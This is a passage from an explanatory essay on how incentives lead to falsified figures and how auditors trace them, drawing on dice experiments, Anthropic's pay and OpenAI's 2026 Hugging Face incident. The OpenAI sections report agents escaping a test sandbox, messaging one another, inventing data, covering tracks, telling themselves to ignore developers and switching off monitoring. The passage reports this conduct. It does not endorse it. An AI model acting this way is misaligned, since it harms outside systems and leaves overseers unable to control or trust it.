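In the main experiments, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they made the reports themselves. Other participants had a machine report for them. When they had to write explicit rules for the machine, cheating meant spelling out the lie, such as telling it to report a six whenever the die showed a one, and about three-quarters stayed honest. When they only had to set the machine's goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, fewer than one in six stayed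 honest.

In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to either a language model or another person. They did not always ask the model to cheat more often than the person, but the models were much more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Telling the models not to cheat reduced this but usually did not stop it.

The parcel-depot manager needed a clerk who would give in and falsify the record. A manager using an AI agent might meet less resistance, and could truthfully say afterwards that the instruction was only to improve the score. Participants in the experiments knew that choosing profit would produce false reports, but the experiments involved dice and small sums, and do not show how often AI researchers would do the same when a safety test was at stake. The results still suggest that when a machine does the work, the fact that a manager never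 ordered cheating is even weaker evidence of innocence.

Developers can also use AI models to make the ratings behind a published figure. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. The figure measures automation, which is a capability, but it matters for safety because AI that builds better AI could be hard to control.

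New York's schools had a similar arrangement when they marked their own students' exams. There is no evidence that Claude inflated the figure, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude did the marking. If the same model rated the work in both months by the same standard, a constant bias would not explain such a large rise. A change of model or standard might explain part of it, so an outside check would need people to re-rate a sample from each month without knowing which month it came from.

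### Deadlines, competitors and bills

A late safety result can disrupt a release that customers already expect. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving some testers only days with new models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. Both could be true, since automated tests are quicker, but a shorter period leaves less time to investigate an odd result or try the more demanding methods in the cyber example.

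A delay could be expensive for Anthropic. By the time it listed its shares in November 2026, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Revenue targets tied to funding could pressure executives in much the same way as the loan conditions that researchers have linked to false company accounts.

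Anthropic could probably survive a short delay. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what was due within the year. Sharma proposes that finance chiefs calculate the cost of a 90-day delay, including its effect on pay, before the board approves a launch. That would make it harder for them to claim later that a pause was impossible.

Competition may be a stronger pressure than the bills. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. He also reported that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own AI research. A developer that believes this may think that an extra month of testing would give a competitor it considers less careful a month to get ahead. If its competitors reason the same way, all of them will test less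 than they would like.

Anthropic's leaders have unusual protection from shareholders. Its seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders cannot remove the leaders for delaying a model. The company warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Because this protection makes it easier for the founders to put safety first, they would find it harder to blame shareholders if they didn't.

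### What Anthropic pays its executives for

Private companies rarely disclose executive pay, but Anthropic had to before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, received almost $18 million in 2025, including $654,167 in salary and more than $13 million in shares and options. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reported that most of the executives' target pay is share awards that they earn by staying at the company. Anthropic said the aim was to keep its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value.

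In 2026 the executives received further awards, whose performance condition was that the registration of the share sale take effect. Press accounts of the prospectus mention no condition tied to a safety result. Boards can evidently set very specific conditions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* reported that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had promised Elon Musk shares if SpaceX reached a value of $7.5 trillion and put a million people on Mars.

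Amodei's annual salary of $1.38 million is small compared with the value of his shares. He owns about 240.6 million, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion, so a 1 per cent rise in the share price would add roughly $200 million, about 145 times his salary. He and the other co-founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares to charity. If he does, he would still gain about $40 million from a 1 per cent rise.

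Large shareholdings don't necessarily encourage false figures. Armstrong and colleagues linked false accounts more to rewards for taking risks than to the size of an executive's stake. Anthropic's founders mainly hold shares, which lose value in a scandal or disaster as readily as they gain it in a success. They must also wait up to a year before selling most of them.

Paying Anthropic's executives a bonus for low scores on dangerous-capability tests could encourage weak tests, just as BP's bonuses for low injury rates gave workers a reason to hide injuries. Paying for thorough testing, or for finding problems before release, would be safer, though staff could game those measures too. Vas Narasimhan could propose linking executive pay to safety results, since he sits on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and chairs its pay committee, according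 to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

### Test engineers who own shares

Staff at AI developers can have a very large financial stake in their employer's reputation, unlike hospital clerks and railway workers, whose stake was limited to their jobs and perhaps a small bonus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported that holders of Anthropic's share options stood to gain $98.2 billion at the June 2026 share value. The company had 5,300 employees in September. The filing does not disclose how the options are distributed, and early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

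Non-founder employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day of trading, so some had a direct interest in the share price that week. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as grappling with what could happen if its staff became extraordinarily wealthy, while it offered base salaries above $400,000 to compete for them.

The rule used for the parcel depot also applies to an engineer who owns shares in the developer. Suppose the engineer owns 50,000 shares at $83, and an honest test result would delay a model and cut the share price by 5 per cent. Hiding the result saves the engineer about $207,500. If investors later discover the deception and the price falls by 38 per cent, the average loss after enforcement action over false accounts, the engineer loses about $1.58 million. Counting only the shares, the engineer gains on average from hiding the result if the chance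 of discovery is below about 13 per cent.

The break-even point of 13 per cent does not depend on the number of shares. For a chief executive with 200 million shares, both the gain and the loss would be 4,000 times the engineer's. The engineer also risks being fired, which matters more to someone with fewer shares, and a single test result will seldom move the share price by 5 per cent. But both would benefit from a good result, so an engineer with shares, unlike the clerk at the depot, might alter a result without being asked.

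Almost everyone who handled the figure may have gained from it, so gain is harder to use as a clue to who started the misreporting. Owning shares can also give engineers a reason to speak up, because a hidden danger could eventually make those shares worthless. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic has altered a safety result for money.

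## Testing and disclosure at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools to carry out a task without instructions for each step. OpenAI described such agents as taking dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. This description does not establish whether OpenAI's leaders rushed the tests, whether its staff missed clear warnings, or whether the company misled the public about its precautions.

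### What the agents were doing

In August OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, about agents that were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment designed to keep agents off the public internet, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Switching off safeguards makes the result more informative, but a model that escapes from such a test does so without some of its usual restraints.

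The agents were trying to pass a test of dangerous ability, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had looked for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR, which later studied the attack with Redwood Research, another independent group, thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Either kind of cheating could have raised the models' scores and made them look more dangerous, so a manager who wanted a reassuring result would have had no reason to ask for it.

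### Warnings between May and July

OpenAI's report gives dates for the warnings and some indication of who saw them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left one another messages in a shared software store, and some got onto the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples of both around 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff, who advised that the run need not stop |
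| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the software store, and shut it down | Incident responders. Leaders of incident response did not grasp that agents were communicating |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed | The report does not say who approved this |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack at the time |
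| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Responders, who told Hugging Face on 20 July |

On this account, staff well below senior leadership missed two good chances to prevent the attack. The team that saw the agents' messages in May does not seem to have alerted the incident response leaders, and the on-call staff let a test continue after an alarm.

The decision in June may have a fairly innocent explanation. A hacking test naturally sets off hacking alarms, so an engineer on call could easily have taken this one for normal activity. To blame the on-call staff, we would also need to know whether they could stop a test without permission, and what happened to people who delayed one. By 7 July OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker, so whoever restarted the tests may have believed the problem was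 fixed, but the agents found another flaw.

The outside investigators could not settle who was responsible for the missed warnings. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore did not cover the team's observations in May, the decision on 27 June or the response after 19 July. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own report for those events, and a company has an interest in how it divides blame between its engineers and executives.

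### Two employees' emails to executives

The *New York Times* account puts more of the blame on executives. In an article that DT Next republished, the newspaper said two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

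The *Times* had seen messages containing the employees' concerns, which document that they gave a warning. The claim that OpenAI did nothing about it rests on the employees' anonymous accounts. The article neither names nor quotes the executives who replied. It discloses that the *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

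OpenAI's report partly supports the employees. It concludes that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, so OpenAI had better monitoring available but had not used it in these tests. Monitoring was only part of the problem, however, because on 27 June the alarm worked and staff let the run continue.

The release schedule is also an incomplete explanation. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release mainly carried out the attack, so no launch date depended directly on that model. Executives may still have wanted its results quickly to help with later models, or a habit of hurrying may have spread from release tests to research.

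If the *Times* account is right, executives saved time by going ahead, and doing so did them no harm until the attack. Nobody has shown that any of them earned a bonus for meeting a deadline. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved. Their account does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails or replied to them.

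### How quickly OpenAI told the public

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July, a day after finding the evidence. OpenAI (2026) also promised a technical report and said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review.

The company was slower to disclose less serious incidents. On 16 September it published six more, the earliest from the previous October, along with a framework for reporting such cases in future. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe what the models had done:

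- An unreleased model added instructions to its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- In training, GPT-5.6 Sol aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model that could not find a company's earnings figures made them up, after searching for leaked passwords to data services.
- Two cases involved putting files on public websites, in one of them against instructions to use only local files.
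- Models passed requests and answers between training exercises that should have been separate.
- Models left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating.

Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six cases came from unreleased models or training runs. The cover-up instructions were part of those cases rather than a seventh incident.

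Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Suppose the framework had existed in May, and the team that saw agents using the internet without permission had flagged the incident on 26 May as needing a minor investigation. If the 12 days had been counted from that date, OpenAI's target for publication would have been 11 June, a month before agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff could have put the case on the slower track for complex investigations, or delayed publication for security or legal reasons.

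Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if others overrule them. An appeal would help more if middle managers were blocking bad news, as some did at Wells Fargo, than if senior leaders were blocking it. The two employees in the *Times* account had already written to top executives.

California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. IBTimes UK does not report when OpenAI discovered the access or when it notified the Australian government, so the article is not enough to judge whether OpenAI delayed telling Australia.

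### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first brought by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but has not yet proved them.

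The complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public. It says OpenAI gave assurances of robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while failing to follow its own policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI's timeline may help the state, because an internal team had seen an agent get onto the internet by late May. But the person who approved a public assurance may not have known what that team had seen. As with Atlanta's superintendent, it matters whether senior people knew or only should have known.

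The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

Bonta blames the attack on an "internal culture" that put growth and speed before safety. That is an accusation against the company's leadership, but it does not identify a decision or who made it. The state has named OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and may name up to 100 others later. To show that a culture caused the attack, the state would need evidence such as the employees' emails, the executives' replies, and records of what happened to staff who held up a test.

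The complaint also says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says instead that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it then contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that the stolen credentials matched. In both accounts, OpenAI did not recognise the attack while it was happening.

The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's testing, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted a violation for every person who received a misleading assurance. Court-ordered changes to testing could also cost OpenAI far more than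 the penalties.

No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported the suit. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no answer from OpenAI in court.

### More than 80 cases

California Attorney General Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 cases in which agents under test escaped its control. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest 80 similar attacks. The six incidents from September show how much such cases can vary, since inventing an earnings figure is much less dangerous than breaking into another company.

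In the complaint, California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that California appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It also pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and disclosure framework as evidence of transparency.

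The *Times* noted that three other developers, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had revealed that their models had escaped tests and attacked outside systems. But it said OpenAI had the largest known number of worrying incidents, and some of the most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the newspaper that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, though he thought other companies were not much better.

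The number of known incidents is a poor way to compare developers, because it depends on how hard each developer looks for incidents and how much it discloses. OpenAI may look worse partly because it reports more honestly, or it could have had more incidents. Some people suspected that the railway contractor Carillion also looked worse because it reported more honestly. To find out whether this is true of OpenAI, someone would need to search several developers' records in the same way and compare each developer's number of incidents with the amount of testing it had done.

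An equal number of incidents at every laboratory would not answer the claim about misleading statements, because a company with the same problem as its competitors could still have told the public that it had the problem under control.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's actions after the attack suggest that it doesn't always put speed first. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In late September, after its latest model got past new safeguards and reached the internet, it announced a pause in training its most advanced models. A review also found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed.

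On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns raised by its researchers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its instructions authorised. The bad result reached people who could stop the release, and they did, which is what a safety test should make possible.

By then, however, the incentives had changed, because Bonta had opened an investigation that month and another dangerous release could have harmed OpenAI far more than a delay. The decision to hold back a model under those conditions does not show what OpenAI's leaders would have done in the spring, when two employees say they warned executives in private. The pauses also do not show which change mattered most, because OpenAI altered its security, monitoring, training and reporting within a few months.

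### When the model invents the data

This record shows weak containment, missed warnings and public assurances that California disputes, but it contains no evidence that an OpenAI employee falsified a safety score. The clearest false figures are the earnings that a model generated, and no employee is known to have asked for them.

A model does not fit easily into the three kinds of misreporting. It has no job or bonus at stake, but people set its tasks and decide what to reward in training. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach. The agent kept looking for a way round the restrictions instead of reporting that the task was impossible. Managers with unreachable sales targets at the telecommunications company also looked for weaknesses in the system. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be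 highly persistent, which helps with honest work but is dangerous when a task has no honest solution.

Responsibility for a model's false record should usually fall on the people who designed its training and tasks, and those who decided how closely to monitor it. Calling the model "rogue" can hide this, much as Wells Fargo's talk of a dishonest 1 per cent distracted from its sales goals. But frontline staff may still share the blame, for example if an engineer ignored a clear rule about when to stop a run.

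Investigators can also repeat an event with a model and change one condition at a time, which they could never do with a clerk. Suppose they give a model the same request for earnings figures 1,000 times with the data available and 1,000 times without it. If it invents figures in 5 runs with the data and 300 without it, the missing data is the main trigger. They could then change the instructions or the training and see whether the number falls.

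This works only if the model behaves in the repeat as it did originally and leaves an accurate record of what it did. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models at the two companies had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources' claims are hard to check, but according to the lawsuit, OpenAI itself reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents did this during any of its tests, OpenAI's count of more than 80 cases could be too low even if every employee reported honestly.

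## How auditors trace false figures and the incentives behind them

An auditor who doubts a figure has to find out whether it is false and, if so, who is responsible. These questions need different evidence. A cluster of ambulance response times just inside a limit can suggest that somebody changed them, but not who did. Login records can identify the person who made the change, but that person may only have been following an instruction.

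### The bunching test

Suppose an ambulance service has to reach urgent calls within 8 minutes. An auditor counts the responses in each minute and fits a smooth curve using only the counts well away from the limit, as the researchers did with New York's exam scores. The curve predicts 100 responses between 7 and 8 minutes and 90 between 8 and 9, but the service recorded 140 and 50. Since there are 40 more than predicted just inside the limit and 40 fewer just outside it, about 40 responses seem to have moved from over 8 minutes to under.

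It matters that the excess and the gap are the same size. If the service had recorded 140 and 90, there would be 40 extra responses with no gap beside them, and somebody might have invented those calls or moved them from much further out.

According to the World Bank's guide *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, the method assumes that results move in only one direction and only a short distance, and that the counts would follow a smooth curve without manipulation. Nobody can observe that curve, so the estimate depends partly on how the auditor draws it. If another reasonable curve predicted 110 and 80, the estimate would fall from 40 to 30. Auditors should therefore repeat the test with different curves and vary how wide a range they leave out around the limit.

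Even a clear bunch can have an innocent cause:

- Staff may have made a real extra effort near the deadline. A controller who sees one crew running late can send a nearer one. That also turns 9-minute responses into 7-minute ones, and the patients really do get help sooner.
- Staff who write times by hand may round them, as one English ambulance service did. Rounding should cause similar spikes at 7 and 9 minutes, so a much larger one at 8 needs another explanation.
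- Whoever set the target may have put it where most results already fell.

The auditor can check whether response times also bunch at 8 minutes on calls that have no 8-minute target. If they do not, rounding is unlikely to explain the bunching on calls that have the target. Real effort still could, because controllers have more reason to hurry crews on those calls. Only an independent record of when the ambulance arrived can show whether crews really got there within 8 minutes.

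The test also misses false entries that are far from the target. Schedulers at US veterans' hospitals often recorded a 50-day wait as zero days, so an auditor looking for a cluster of waits just under the 14-day target could have missed these false entries.

### Checking a report against another record

The bunching test helps the auditor decide where to look, although it cannot identify which 40 of the 140 responses somebody moved. If 40 of the 140 are false, a random sample of ten has about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. An auditor sampling from all 4,000 of the service's calls would need to check more than 300 to have the same chance.

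For each sampled ambulance call, the auditor compares the reported time with a source record, such as data from the vehicle's satellite tracker. The comparison is useful only if the people under suspicion could not have changed the source record too, so a log typed up by the same control room would prove little.

Where auditors start also affects which false figures they can find. Checking each entry in a report against the evidence exposes invented entries, such as the accounts that Wells Fargo's customers had never agreed to, but it can't expose a missing injury, because there is no entry to check. To find omissions, auditors have to start from source records and look for each event in the report, as researchers did when they compared insurance records with contractors' injury logs at the construction site.

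Some figures, such as the amount of smoke a factory chimney released in a given month, have no second record to check against. The auditor has to measure the smoke again, using the same method and without warning. This has to happen soon after the first reading, because the factory could change over several months and the two readings could then differ even if neither was falsified.

### The Gujarat experiment

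In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) remeasured pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested whether different incentives would make the auditors there more honest.

From 1996, Gujarat required certain polluting plants to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

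The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the readings. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the usual system, auditors reported 93 per cent of readings as within the limit, and 73 per cent as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range, and 59 per cent over the limit.

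If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were, the engineers' readings would also have bunched just under the limit. The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper for an auditor than measuring properly, even at a clean plant.

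The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning.
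- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of all pollution readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Bunching continued, however, with auditors still putting 39 per cent of particle readings in the narrow band, where the engineers found 14 per cent.

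Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm's audits under the two systems, the researchers found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new one. A firm could employ several teams, so the same individuals may not have done both kinds of audit. Still, this is strong evidence that firms able to report honestly chose not to when the plant was the customer, and that the false reports were not mainly due to a few dishonest firms.

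The researchers could not test the four changes separately, but they argue that each would be weaker alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would want a reputation for leniency even with random checks. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay and keep inventing readings. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, which is some evidence that this pay had an effect of its own. That comparison was not randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time.

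Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, with the reduction concentrated among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

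Plant owners, auditors and the regulator shared responsibility in Gujarat. Owners could look for an auditor who would give them a favourable report, auditors invented readings to keep the owners' business, and the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it gave most of them only a formal review.

### Comparing units and following managers

Investigators can rarely change the incentive for some people and not others, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But organisations often move managers while the target stays the same.

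In a hypothetical case, an ambulance service has a northern and a southern region with the same 8-minute target. An auditor estimates that staff falsely recorded 30 per cent of narrow misses as on time in the north and 5 per cent in the south. The auditor compares percentages rather than totals because a region with worse roads will have more narrow misses. The northern manager then moves to run the southern region. If the southern rate rises to 25 per cent and the northern rate falls to 6 per cent, the manager is probably the cause. If neither rate changes, the more likely explanation is the northern staff's habits or something in the north that makes the target harder to meet.

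The organisation may have sent a demanding manager to a region because its figures were already getting worse, so the auditor should check whether the false entries began before the manager arrived. One move can also be a coincidence, so several managers moving in different directions would be much better evidence.

### What an edit log can and cannot reveal

A good edit log records who changed an entry, when, and what it was before. The records at Canberra Hospital in Australia were too poor to show all this. The accounting firm PwC found about 11,700 altered emergency department records, roughly 6 per cent of the total, according to iTnews' *Canberra Hospital embroiled in data scandal*. A senior hospital executive admitted making changes. The local news site CityNews reported that she had used four generic log-ins, which did not identify her by name.

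The Australian Capital Territory's auditor-general thought other people had probably altered records too, because the executive's admission did not seem to account for all the changes. But according to the report's conclusions, reproduced by RiotACT, the controls were so weak that auditors could not use the system to identify anyone with certainty. The auditor-general recommended fixing the gaps in user access and improving the checks on published figures.

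The log did not record why she had done it either. The executive said she had been under pressure and fearful, CityNews reported, and the auditor-general told a committee that managerial pressure to improve the department's performance had led to the tampering. A separate report for the territory's government found no indication that senior management had directed the changes, according to CityNews. This looks like misreporting under pressure by someone fairly senior. But the government had an interest in clearing its own managers, and a spoken order would not appear in the log.

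### Asking staff, and tracing warnings upward

Staff can describe an order that left no record, but they may be afraid to answer. Randomised response gives them some protection. Suppose an auditor asks 200 control-room staff whether a supervisor has ever told them to enter a false time. Each person tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. About 100 people should say yes because of the coin. If 120 say yes, about 20 of the other 100, or 20 per cent, have probably received such an instruction.

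Nobody can tell from one person's yes whether that person has accused a supervisor, but this protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people, the estimate could easily be wrong by 14 percentage points in either direction, so the method suits large organisations better than small teams.

The wording of auditors' questions also matters. Auditors of US veterans' clinics asked about instructions from "supervisors or others", which could include colleagues. Auditors should ask who gave the instruction and what the person said. They should also contact staff directly, because some line managers at Network Rail deliberately kept a notice about a confidential reporting line from their teams.

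An auditor traces warnings upward by finding out whom each complainant told, whom that person told, and what each of them did next. If warnings from different places all stop with the same manager, that manager may have been shielding senior leaders or deceiving them. If the warnings reached someone who could have changed the target but didn't, the leadership is harder to defend. A lack of written warnings is weak evidence that nobody knew, since people may have learned not to put bad news in writing.

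| Method | Suggests an order | Suggests pressure | Suggests independent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare units | False entries are common under one manager and rare under others with the same target | They are common wherever the target is hard to meet | They vary between teams that share a manager and a target |
| Follow people who move | They start when a manager arrives and stop when that manager leaves | They continue under a new manager until the target changes | They follow a particular clerk or teacher |
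| Read the edit log | Someone changes many records at once, using a manager's login | Many people make small changes as a deadline approaches | One person makes changes that have little to do with the target |
| Ask staff | Several people separately describe the same instruction | They describe threats and impossible targets, but no instruction | They say they wanted to help someone, or themselves |
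| Trace warnings | A superior tells people to falsify figures or hide the evidence | Leaders hear that staff are cheating and keep the target | Superiors had no warning, and staff hid the entries from them |

Auditors should not decide a case on a single result from this table. If false entries begin when a manager arrives, that manager may have shouted about the target every morning without asking anyone to record a false time. Only a witness or a document can establish what the manager said.

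### Carrying out an incentive audit

An organisation can carry out an incentive audit before anyone suspects a false figure. For each target, the auditors ask whose pay or job depends on it, who records the results, who checks them, and what happens to people who report bad news. The answers for an invented ambulance service might look like this.

| Target | Whose pay or job depends on it | Who records it | Who checks it | What happens to people who report bad news |
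|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach urgent calls within 8 minutes | The chief executive and the control-room manager | Control-room staff, using a shared login | The control-room manager | Staff must explain each miss to the manager |
| Inspect every ambulance weekly | The workshop supervisor, through a bonus | Mechanics | An outside garage, which re-inspects 5 per cent without warning | A mechanic who failed several vehicles lost overtime |
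| Answer complaints within 25 days | Nobody directly | Complaints officers | A board committee, which reads 20 files a month | The board sends extra staff to clear the backlog |

The 8-minute target is the most dangerous because the control-room manager gains from a good figure, supervises the people who record it and is the only person who checks it. The shared login would also hide who made a false entry. The service could give everyone their own login and have someone outside the control room compare the times with the ambulances' trackers. The workshop has a better check, but the mechanic's lost overtime gives the others a reason to pass unsafe vehicles, and checking 5 per cent of inspections will miss most of the unsafe vehicles they pass.

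An auditor who relied on policy documents would miss much of this. The overtime would appear in payslips and rotas, and staff could explain why it stopped. Wells Fargo's internal auditors reviewed the branches' bonus schemes without interviewing any bankers. Auditors should also ask about incentives other than money, because the section managers at Network Rail cared more about reprimands and their league table position than about bonuses.

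### Certification and recovery of pay

Organisations can also try to make leaders personally answerable for their figures. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies to certify their accounts, and makes it a crime to knowingly certify false ones. Signing makes it harder for an executive to claim later that someone else was responsible for the accounts.

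An executive's signature certifying the figures does not guarantee that the executive has checked them. Investigators found that Atlanta's superintendent, Beverly Hall, had signed a false certificate, and in 2013 the veterans' health service excused its hospital directors from signing. A chief executive may also ask division managers to sign for their own figures first. Their signatures are a useful record of who vouched for what, but they also let the chief executive blame the managers if the figures turn out to be false.

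Company accounts offer only indirect evidence that certification deters fraud. Armstrong and colleagues found a link between strong incentives and SEC cases in an earlier period. That link did not appear in the years around Sarbanes-Oxley, but the Act changed several rules at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of certification.

Recovery of pay, or clawback, means taking back a bonus earned on a false figure. It is a weak deterrent by itself because it leaves the cheat no worse off than an honest colleague who missed the target. The manager of the parcel depot, who had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, gained 1,000 on average by cheating. If the company also took back the 5,000 bonus when it caught the manager, the average gain would halve to 500.

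The main advantage of clawing back bonuses is that a company can do it even if nobody can prove that the leader who gained from a false figure asked for it. Under rules that the SEC adopted in 2022, American listed companies must recover excess performance pay from executives after certain corrections to their accounts, whether or not the executives were at fault. With a clawback, a manager who presses a clerk to cheat risks at least the bonus. But if only one false figure in ten is detected, as at the depot, the manager would keep the 5,000 bonus nine times out of ten and lose only that bonus the other time, so the company also needs a penalty for pressing staff to cheat.

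Wells Fargo's board took back or withheld senior leaders' pay only after the scandal, so the case provides no evidence about whether those leaders would have behaved differently if they had expected to lose pay.

### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

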